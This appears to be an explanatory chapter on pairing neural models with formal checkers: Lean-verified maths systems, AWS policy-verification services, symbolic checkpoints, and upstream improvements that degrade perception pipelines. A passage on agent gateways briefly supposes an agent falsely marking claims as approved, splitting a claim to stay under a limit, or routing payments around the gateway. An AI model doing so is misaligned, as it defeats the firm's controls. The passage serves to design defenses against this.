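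For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on hundreds of thousands of variants written by Gemini, such as simpler cases or possible intermediate results, until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past non-geometry IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, all translated by hand.

| Average computing per problem | IMO, 258 problems (%) | Putnam, 189 problems (%) |
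|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 chip-days, with variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 chip-days, with variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about 150 of the IMO problems and 106 of the Putnam problems. It solved 75.7 per cent of the IMO problems in number theory but 20.3 per cent of those in combinatorics. The main training had already taken about 80,000 chip-days, and translating the practice problems about 100,000.

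### The 2024 Olympiad

Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that contest problems use, so Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof together with AlphaGeometry 2. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the new version had a stronger language model, about ten times as much training data and a geometry language that could express more problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 per cent of the IMO's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for the original.

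Experts translated the contest problems into formal statements by hand. The judges had agreed to this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve formal statements. The experts tried for the whole first day to translate one combinatorics problem, without success. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five non-geometry problems, which happened to be the three that AlphaProof solved.

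Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that …". For each of these, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof had up to ten minutes to refute each one. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 per cent to another, but only 7 per cent to the hardest.

AlphaProof then needed two to three days for each of its three solutions. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

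### What the guarantee covers

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that Lean's kernel has no errors. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so nobody needs to know whether the network's internal reasons were good. Hubert and colleagues ran a final check on every proof with the standard version of Lean and confirmed that each proof used only the three axioms that mathematicians working in Lean commonly accept.

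The guarantee also stops at the formal statement. Suppose someone wants to state a condition for whole numbers that are below 3 or above 5, but writes "and" instead of "or":

∀ n, (n < 3 ∧ n > 5) → n² = 7

No number is both below 3 and above 5, so the statement has no exceptions and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though no whole number has a square of 7. This example is invented, but Hubert and colleagues found contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a public collection of school contest problems. They also found false statements there, and other mistranslations among the Putnam problems.

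AlphaGeometry's solution to a 2004 problem has a subtler fault. The original question requires a point P to lie between B and C, but the translation requires only that the three points be on one line, so P could lie beyond C. The system proved the translated statement, and its proof showed that one of the assumptions was unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues fairly describe this as discovering a more general theorem, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that P lies between B and C, as the contest required.

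Trying to disprove a translation can expose a false one, but not one that is true but too easy. If experts have already written a correct version, AlphaProof can try to prove the two equivalent. For a new problem, someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof. *NL2AGBench* (2026), a test of translation into AlphaGeometry's language, still describes the translation step as a key bottleneck.

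### Easy to instruct, hard to question

Chiatti and colleagues use these systems to illustrate their four RAIL principles, each of which is a scale for comparing designs:

- **Reasoning:** how far the system reasons in explicit steps.
- **Assurances:** how firmly it meets stated requirements.
- **Interfacing:** how well people can put knowledge into it and get explanations out.
- **Learning:** how far its behaviour comes from data, from supplied knowledge or from both.

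AlphaProof does well on assurances because Lean checks its proofs. On interfacing, Chiatti and colleagues find that users can easily supply new rules or lemmas (smaller theorems used in later proofs), but the system can't explain why it chose a particular step. In the triangle example, the proof explains why D works but not why the network chose the midpoint of BC over a point on AB. The network gives only a probability for that choice.

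This finding rests on the design of the systems, not on experiments with users, and I would separate two kinds of steering within it.

People can control exactly which steps count as valid, because the system can't use a rule that someone has removed. Adding a lemma makes it available, but a network that wasn't trained with it may rarely propose it. Hubert and colleagues added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics to Lean, but AlphaProof could learn to use these during training.

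### Gold-medal scores without a checker

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet, code or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former IMO winners graded the proofs, so the score didn't come from the IMO. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also credits Google DeepMind with gold-medal performance, but doesn't name the graders.

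The OpenAI model scored higher than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had a year earlier, took hours instead of days, and didn't need the problems translated into Lean. The problems were different, and scores can depend on the harness, the software around a model. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a system doesn't need a formal checker to solve problems at this level.

It did need three experts to read its proofs. That is manageable for six problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that anyone could hire enough people to grade the proofs needed for training. Language models can also write Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested the combination of language models and Lean on open research problems, because they think unreliability limits the use of language models in mathematics.

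### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

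OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

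Lean is good at catching this kind of mistake. A step with the wrong sign normally fails the check, and a proof that relies on another result isn't complete until Lean has a proof of that result too. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had done something similar in August, when it released ten results with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry".

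When an argument has no Lean proof, an expert has to read all of it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant, but only one that Lean had verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

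Formalising a proof takes extra time, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians recommends formal proofs wherever possible.

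People still have to check that the formal statement behind a Lean proof is right. Research results leave more room for error than contest problems, because their definitions are often newer and more complicated. Lean also can't establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't make the argument easy to follow, either. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

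### Checkers outside mathematics

Trinh and colleagues say that transferring AlphaGeometry's method to another field requires the field's objects and definitions in code, a way to generate random starting situations, an engine that derives consequences, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to its premises. Even in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, the work of putting objects and definitions into code is only at an early stage.

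Software comes closest. Hubert and colleagues mention CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) whose developers used a proof assistant to prove it correct. Such proofs have usually taken experts a lot of work, and they require an exact statement of what the program should do. Most programmers rely on tests instead, which check only the cases someone has thought to try.

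Algorithms for well-defined calculations also suit this approach. AlphaTensor, also from Google DeepMind, looks for ways to multiply tables of numbers with fewer multiplications, and ordinary algebra can confirm that a proposed method gives the right product. In Go, a program can check whether a move is legal, but it is harder to check whether the move is good. A firm can translate its written policies into logic, with the same risk of translating them wrongly.

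In physics, designers can build a law such as the conservation of energy into a network so that its predictions always obey the law. Chiatti and colleagues point out that this guarantee is useful only to the extent that the assumed law is correct. Measurements are still needed to tell whether the predictions match a real machine.

There is no comparable way to prove that a perception task, such as reading the amount on a receipt, was done correctly. A second network could read the receipt as a cross-check, but it might misread the same smudged digit.

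## Company rules kept outside the language model

A firm's written policies are easier to put into logic than a photograph of a receipt, because many of their sentences already have the form "if … then …". The expense rule was an example with a single limit, but real policies have hundreds of rules, which people revise often and don't always word clearly. Some firms now let language models answer questions about these policies or act under them.

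### A checkpoint between components

In March 2026, Schuler and colleagues proposed a general design for keeping such rules outside the model. They place a checkpoint, which they call a symbolic seam, between one component and the next. The seam accepts only data of a stated form, tests the data against a numbered version of the rules and records what happened. They define a seam φ by four parts:

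Seam(φ) = ⟨T_in, T_out, C⁽ᵛ⁾, S_trace⟩

When the system runs, the seam takes an input and the current rules, and returns an output, a status and a record (the "trace"):

φ : T_in × C⁽ᵛ⁾ → T_out × Status × Trace

The expenses firm could put a seam between the network that reads receipts and the component that pays claims:

| Part | Meaning | In the expense system |
|---|---|---|
| T_in | what may enter | a category from a fixed list (meal, travel, hotel) and an amount in euros |
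| T_out | what may leave | the same claim, plus who handles it next |
| C⁽ᵛ⁾ | version v of the rules | version 7, which includes "meals over 75 euros need approval" |
| S_trace | the form of the record | the version number and the evidence for the decision |

For the receipt of 84 euros, the seam computes:

φ(⟨meal, 84⟩, C⁽⁷⁾) = (⟨meal, 84, manager⟩, approval needed, ⟨7, 84 > 75⟩)

The seam rejects any category that isn't on the fixed list, so it would catch the earlier failure in which a new network wrote "restaurant" instead of "meal". It would still accept a hotel bill that a network labels "meal", because "meal" is on the list.

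Schuler and colleagues set four requirements for every seam. The data that cross it must have a declared structure and meaning, so people can inspect and test them. People must be able to add, change and withdraw rules without retraining the whole system. The system must record each decision as it makes it, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Finally, unless the interface itself changes, a change on one side of the seam must have only a limited effect on the other, and engineers must be able to diagnose that effect. This requirement is meant to contain a problem that engineers of learned systems call "changing anything changes everything".

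An auditor can use the record to establish that the system followed version 7 of the rules, but not why the network read the amount as 84. People often want more explanation than this, but Schuler and colleagues accept the limit and would have engineers rely mainly on checking whether the system followed its stated rules.

They also want the declared form to cover how reliable a network is. For example, the receipt reader might have to be right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. To check this, the firm would need a large sample of receipts with known amounts, and a new sample whenever the kinds of receipts it handles change.

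### One policy change in three designs

Schuler and colleagues compare three designs for their office assistant. When an approval rule changes, the work depends on where the rule is:

| Location of the rule | What people change | How they check the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | the training data, and then the model by retraining it | they test the whole system again |
| Prompts | the wording of one or more prompts | they have no agreed interface to test against |
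| A seam | the rule set, which gets a new version number | they rerun the tests for that seam and can return to the old version |

A policy change can be confined to the rule set only if the existing fields already contain the facts it needs. The receipt reader reports only a category and an amount, so raising the meal limit from 75 to 100 euros requires a change only to the rules. But if the firm decides that every meal with alcohol needs approval, someone has to add a field for alcohol to the interface, train the network to fill it in and check each component that receives the claim.

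Schuler and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment. Besides the faithfulness of records, they leave open how an interface can describe variable outputs and remain checkable, what tools people would need to compare and undo versions of their rules, and how engineers can estimate the effect of a changed rule or a new component without exhaustive testing. The last question is about the design's main promise, which is still unproven. They suggest testing the promise by changing policies and swapping components, then measuring how far each change spreads, how much checking it requires and how often it breaks an interface.

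They concede that end-to-end training can perform better, so for them the practical decision is where keeping components separate is worth a possible loss in performance.

### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. It became generally available in August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All but one of them list AWS as an employer.

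Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model translates the policy document piece by piece into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. The translation consists of rules and a list of variables, each described in English. Because the same concept may get different names in different pieces, the service merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The company's experts can then read the rules, either in SMT-LIB or as English sentences built from fixed templates, and correct them.

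Language models translate each question and the chatbot's answer into premises P, which describe the situation, and a conclusion C, which is the chatbot's claim. A solver then compares them with the policy's rules M. In the table, ⊨ means "logically implies" and ¬ means "not".

| Result | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | the described situation contradicts the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | the claim must be false |
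| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | the claim must be true |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows | the claim may be true or false |

The service tests for "impossible" first because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If the rules and the premises contradicted each other, the solver could "prove" any claim the chatbot made.

To reduce translation errors, three language models translate each answer separately. The solver compares the translations by what they imply, so formulas that look different can still match. By default, all three translations must support a claim before the service gives a verdict on it. Otherwise, the service reports an ambiguous translation, with a case where two translations give different results. It also reports text that doesn't fit the policy's variables or is too long to process.

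### A visit to the park

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a policy on park admission:

- Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40 per cent discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final fee with credits worth $1 each. They can buy credits in fives, at $3 for five, but anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 per cent.
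- A 10 per cent tax applies to the "final expense".

SMT-LIB puts each operator before the values it applies to. The rule for the low season and the limit on credits become:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough money. The premises are that she is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40. The conclusion is that she can't enter. She has two main options:

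| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Remainder in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Buying credits reduces her discount but brings the visit to six cents under her budget. The service returns "satisfiable" because the chatbot's claim is true if she doesn't buy credits and false if she does. It also gives an example of each case, so the chatbot can revise its answer.

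Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's original answer. Both mentioned credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without calculating the total. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do the calculation correctly.

The verdict also depends on how the translator reads "final expense". An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the whole fee of $38.125, it would be $3.81 and the total would be $35.94. The visitor could not afford the visit with or without credits, and the chatbot would have been right. A solver can calculate the result of each reading, but it can't determine which one the park intended.

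### How often the service is right

An and colleagues tested the service using ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about documents, where many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made incorrect versions of the answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory answers. This gave them 377 correct question–answer pairs and 186 that the service should not mark as valid. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. The service translated the documents into rules automatically, and nobody corrected the rules.

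The researchers measured soundness, recall and accuracy:

soundness = 1 − incorrect answers approved / all decisions

recall = correct answers approved / all correct answers

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right.

| Method | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4 | 14.9 | 42.4 |
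| The same, with one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4 | 28.0 | 50.2 |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2 | 32.4 | 52.9 |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1 | 55.0 | 67.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several responses | 118 | 976 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 83.8 |

The service approved the fewest incorrect answers of the methods in this table, but it failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct ones. LINC, which also combines language models with logic, approved only one incorrect answer, but its recall was lower, at 6.6 per cent, and it failed to produce a translation in 696 cases.

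Soundness is a lenient measure here. A service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent, and one that approved everything would still score 67 per cent because two thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that a service can raise its soundness by refusing to approve answers, so they also report recall. A customer who sees the word "valid" may care more that 10 of the 179 answers the service approved, or about one in 18, were incorrect.

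An and colleagues argue that the low recall is acceptable because wrongly approving a promise about a loan does more harm than an unnecessary check. If the service doesn't approve an answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to an employee. The trade-off is sensible for a bank with enough employees to handle those questions.

Revising answers in response to feedback can reduce people's work. Researchers tested this on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the translated rules. Three rounds of feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent, but the service that generated the feedback also checked the revised answers.

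On the altered ConditionalQA answers, up to ten rounds raised the share that the service approved from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent. The researchers also had a panel of three language models judge these answers, and it rejected roughly four in ten of those the service had approved, or about 10 per cent of all the final answers. The panel makes mistakes too, so this doesn't establish how many approved answers were wrong, but a rise in approvals is not the same as a rise in correct answers.

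### The figure in the advertising

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) makes its claim in the title. In November 2025, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, also from AWS, claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". Neither announcement explains how AWS measured this. Taken literally, "detecting correct responses" means recall, which was 14.9 per cent in Amazon's own test, while accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4 per cent. The published number closest to the advertised one is soundness, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) had already put above 99 per cent in an earlier version of the research paper.

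AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow business rules. As with AlphaProof, the guarantee covers only the formal statements, but in this system language models write those statements.

No independent test of the service appears to have been published. Outsiders can't repeat Amazon's test exactly, because the altered version of ConditionalQA isn't public. An and colleagues warn that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

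### Making a model fill in a form

A seam or a solver needs its input in a fixed form, while a language model can write anything. Constrained output closes this gap. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Software around the model sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

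p′(w) = p(w) / (total probability of the allowed tokens), for each allowed token w

The software allows only tokens that fit a grammar or a schema. A grammar states how symbols may follow one another, for example that every opening bracket needs a closing one. A schema lists a record's fields and the values each may take. Chiatti and colleagues count these methods among those that give a firm assurance about a network, because a completed output always fits the stated form.

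A schema guarantees the format of the model's output but not that the content is correct. Suppose the amount on a receipt is smudged, and the model gives "illegible" a probability of 0.6, "84" 0.25 and "34" 0.15 (treating each as one token). If the schema requires a number, the software removes "illegible", and the probabilities of "84" and "34" rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The record then contains a well-formed amount and no sign that the model's most likely output was "illegible". A better schema would include "illegible" as a permitted value, which is a small change, but someone has to anticipate the need for it before the receipt is processed.

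A translation into logic can also have the right form but the wrong content. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which covers translating problems for solvers, separates translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. Researchers therefore report how often the solver can run a translation and, separately, how often those that run lead to the right answer. Constraining the output can raise the first figure to 100 per cent without raising the second.

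Even a correct translation and a valid proof can leave a reader with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. As an invented example, suppose a policy requires a manager's approval and a chatbot tells an employee, "You need approval from your manager or the finance director." The sentence follows from the policy, since "A or B" is true whenever A is true, but most employees would conclude that the finance director's approval is enough. Chan and colleagues propose having language models look for such conclusions after the logical check, because the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

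### When the policy is vague

An and colleagues studied vague wording in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy states that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours. It doesn't make clear whether this applies only to people who decided not to travel, although it states that condition in other cases. The policy also covers a death before the day of travel but leaves open whether it covers a death on the day itself.

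People resolved such questions and corrected the translated rules, which took several hours. The researchers then compared the uncorrected and corrected versions on 62 test statements and questions. Correction raised soundness from 96.8 to 100 per cent and recall from 25 to 45.5 per cent, so the corrected version still failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers. The test is small, and the people correcting the rules had used about two thirds of its items while doing so.

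Translating a policy can therefore be useful before the chatbot answers any questions, because it shows the company where the policy is unclear. But whoever settles an unclear passage is also making policy. If an expense policy allows "reasonable" meals and the translator writes "at most 75 euros", the company has a new limit that nobody approved. The rule is easy to read and change, but someone with authority over expenses has to know that it exists.

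### When the translation is wrong

The Ryanair policy also contains a general rule that passengers who didn't take a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation produced both rules but did not make one an exception to the other:

flight operated ∧ passenger did not travel → no refund

denied boarding → refund

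A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated meets both conditions, so the rules require a refund and also forbid it. When the researchers tested a correct answer about such a passenger, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two rules. A person could then add the missing exception to the first rule. Listing the conflicting rules is one of the service's best features, because a language model that simply rejected the answer would not have identified them.

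Errors that cause no contradiction are harder to find. If the translation turns "at least five hours" into "more than five hours", every rule still looks sensible, and only a passenger delayed by exactly five hours gets the wrong answer. The translation can also leave out something important. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". Because the service checks only what the variables can express, it may approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

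Using three translations instead of one reduces such errors in the answers. It cut incorrect approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. It can't help when all three models misread a sentence in the same way, or when the error is in the policy's rules, which all three translations share.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from June 2026, describes a system that translates instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, and tests the resulting rules. An ordinary program rejects rules with faulty syntax, contradictions or no effect. A language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, which is a less reliable check.

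*interwhen* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for turning a policy into checking code. The code must give the right result for every input to a rule, and it must cover every rule in the policy. In one version, a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then writes the checking code in Lean and a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof rules out mismatches between the two, but it does not catch mistakes in the specification.

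In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and then into logic again. A solver compares the two logical versions, and if they differ, the method tries to find and repair the faulty step. They tried this on Texas laws about transport, parks and wildlife. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but a mistake in the first step can go undetected. If "at least five hours" becomes "> 5", an accurate translation back gives "more than five hours", which becomes "> 5" again.

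Specialised training may improve the translators. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains models on questions and answers generated from policy documents and paired with SMT-LIB translations. But a language model writes those translations too, so its errors can enter the training data.

Concrete examples are often the easiest way for a company's experts to find mistakes in the rules. The AWS service can generate a situation that the rules allow, such as a borrower with a certain credit score and down payment who qualifies for a mortgage. An expert can then judge whether that situation should be possible, even without being able to read SMT-LIB. The company can save these tests and rerun them after changing a rule, though they catch only errors in the situations they cover. It can also keep versions of the policy that don't change. Schuler and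 colleagues want people to change the rules of a seam in a similar way.

### When an action never reaches the checkpoint

Automated Reasoning checks reports its findings but does not block anything. The company's own software must decide whether to send the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the customer for more information. If a programmer forgets to connect a chatbot to the service, its answers go out unchecked. The service also examines an answer only after it is finished, which is too late if the language model has already used a tool to pay a claim.

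AWS has a different product for language models that use tools, known as agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools compares each request with rules in Cedar, and allows or refuses it before the tool runs. A rule for the expenses firm might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_claim", resource)
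when {
  context.category == "meal" &&
  context.amount > 75 &&
  !context.manager_approved
};
```

The rule forbids paying for a meal over 75 euros that no manager has approved. Checking a request is simpler than checking an answer in ordinary language, because the request already has a named tool and separate values, so nobody has to translate each request into logic. A person can write the rule directly, or describe it in ordinary language and have the service convert it. Converting it brings back the risk of a translation error, but only when the rule is new or changes.

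The rule still depends on the values in the request being correct, so a misread amount gets past the gateway just as it got past the rule engine. If the agent fills in the field for the manager's approval, it can enter "true" when no manager has seen the claim, so that value has to come from the approval system. The agent could also split a meal of 84 euros into two claims of 42, and each would pass. To prevent that, the firm needs a rule about the total for one meal and a record of earlier claims to check new ones against.

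The gateway also controls only the requests that go through it. AWS promises reliable enforcement for actions that an agent takes through the gateway, however the agent is coded. If the agent can also run its own programs and reach the bank over the internet, it may be able to make the same payment without the rule applying. Changing the 75 in the Cedar rule would then affect only payments made through the gateway.

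A newer AWS service, Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, tries to close off such routes. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it denies an agent access to every tool and network destination unless someone has allowed it. A language model drafts the rules from the company's documents and logs, and automated reasoning checks them for conflicts and for paths to resources the agent should not reach. The rules apply outside the agent's harness, so the agent can't rewrite them.

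Before approving a change, a team can see which situations and recorded requests the change would block. Schuler and colleagues left open how to estimate a change's effects, and this check addresses that question, at least for requests like those the agent has made before. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow airline policy. LoanLogics, which makes software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reasons for each decision. Greenlight is a preview product, and Help Net Security gives no figures for how many forbidden requests it stops or how many legitimate ones it blocks by mistake.

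## Driving perception systems: when a better part makes a worse whole

People can predict the effect of changing the limit in an expense rule. The effect of replacing a trained network is harder to predict, as with the new receipt reader that wrote "restaurant" instead of "meal". Engineers still replace networks often, because better ones keep appearing. A self-driving car may have one network that estimates distances and others that use those distances to find cars and pedestrians, with a different team working on each. If changes stayed local, each team could improve its own network without harming the others.

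In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to argue that learned systems make it impossible to improve one part in isolation. They called this entanglement "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and symbolic interfaces between parts are meant to contain it. Engineers can fully specify ordinary software components, but they use machine learning where they can't write a full specification. So a network trained on another network's output adapts to that output, including its mistakes.

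Suppose a distance network underestimates every distance by 10 per cent. A braking network trained on those estimates learns to brake at an estimated 27 metres, when the obstacle is really 30 metres away. If the distance team then corrects its network without telling anyone, the car will brake at a true 27 metres, three metres too late. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections. They add that a team may not know who uses its output, because other engineers can start reading it from a log without asking.

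### Worse even after retraining

Retraining the braking network on the corrected distances would solve this problem, but retraining is not always enough, according to *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls a change a self-defeating improvement if it reduces the error of an upstream model (one that supplies an input) but makes a downstream model (one that uses that input) worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new input.

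To find out how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into parts. The invented figures below are for a downstream model that sorts objects into two classes by drawing a straight line between them:

| Error rate (%) | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| a: the best possible system | 2 | 2 |
| b: the best possible use of the upstream output | 6 | 4 |
| c: the best straight line | 7 | 11 |
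| d: the line that training finds | 8 | 12 |

The avoidable error is d − a, and it has three terms:

d − a = (b − a) + (c − b) + (d − c)

The upstream error, b − a, comes from what the upstream model supplies. The approximation error, c − b, comes from using too simple a kind of downstream model. The estimation error, d − c, arises because training on limited data doesn't find the best model of that kind. In the example, the upstream error falls from 4 to 2 points, but the approximation error rises from 1 to 7, so the system gets worse.

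The upstream error can rise when an upstream model gets better at something the downstream model doesn't need. For example, a network might learn to separate cats from dogs so well that it represents all dogs in almost the same way. A second network that uses these representations to tell poodles from beagles then loses the differences it relied on, and retraining the second network won't bring them back.

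Red and green points on a sheet of paper can illustrate how the approximation error grows. The old upstream model puts the points in slightly wrong places, but a straight line happens to separate the colours. The new model puts them closer to their true positions, where only a curve can separate them. A downstream model that can draw only straight lines now makes more mistakes.

The estimation error can rise even if the downstream model can draw a curved boundary. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with six labelled points, which may be enough to find a simple boundary that suits the old positions but too few to find the more complicated one that suits the new positions.

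Improving one model can also make the whole system worse when several models feed one downstream component. Suppose three detectors vote on 100 pictures, and each is wrong about a different ten. The majority is right every time. One team then improves the first detector so that it is wrong about only five pictures, but the second detector is also wrong about all five. The first detector's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, but the accuracy of the vote falls from 100 to 95 per cent. Sculley and colleagues had warned that combinations of models often work well because their errors are unrelated.

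### Better disparities, worse detection

Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in a system of a kind that a self-driving car might use. Two cameras sit side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in their two pictures, and a distant object in almost the same position. Engineers call this shift the disparity, and it determines the distance:

distance = C / disparity

The constant C depends on the cameras. One network estimates the disparity at every pixel, and fixed code turns the result into a 3D point cloud. Separate networks then use the pictures and the points to detect cars and pedestrians.

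The old disparity network had learned to minimise errors in distance, while the new one had learned to minimise errors in disparity. On KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, the new network reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. The table gives the average precision of two kinds of detector, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and penalises false detections:

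| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse with the better disparities. The fourth hardly changed on this measure, but its score for locating pedestrians on an overhead map fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The car detectors lost only about one point each, so they are weaker evidence than the pedestrian detector that lost almost seven. Perfect disparities would have helped every detector a great deal (last column), so a large enough improvement upstream does improve the rest of the system, though a small one may not.

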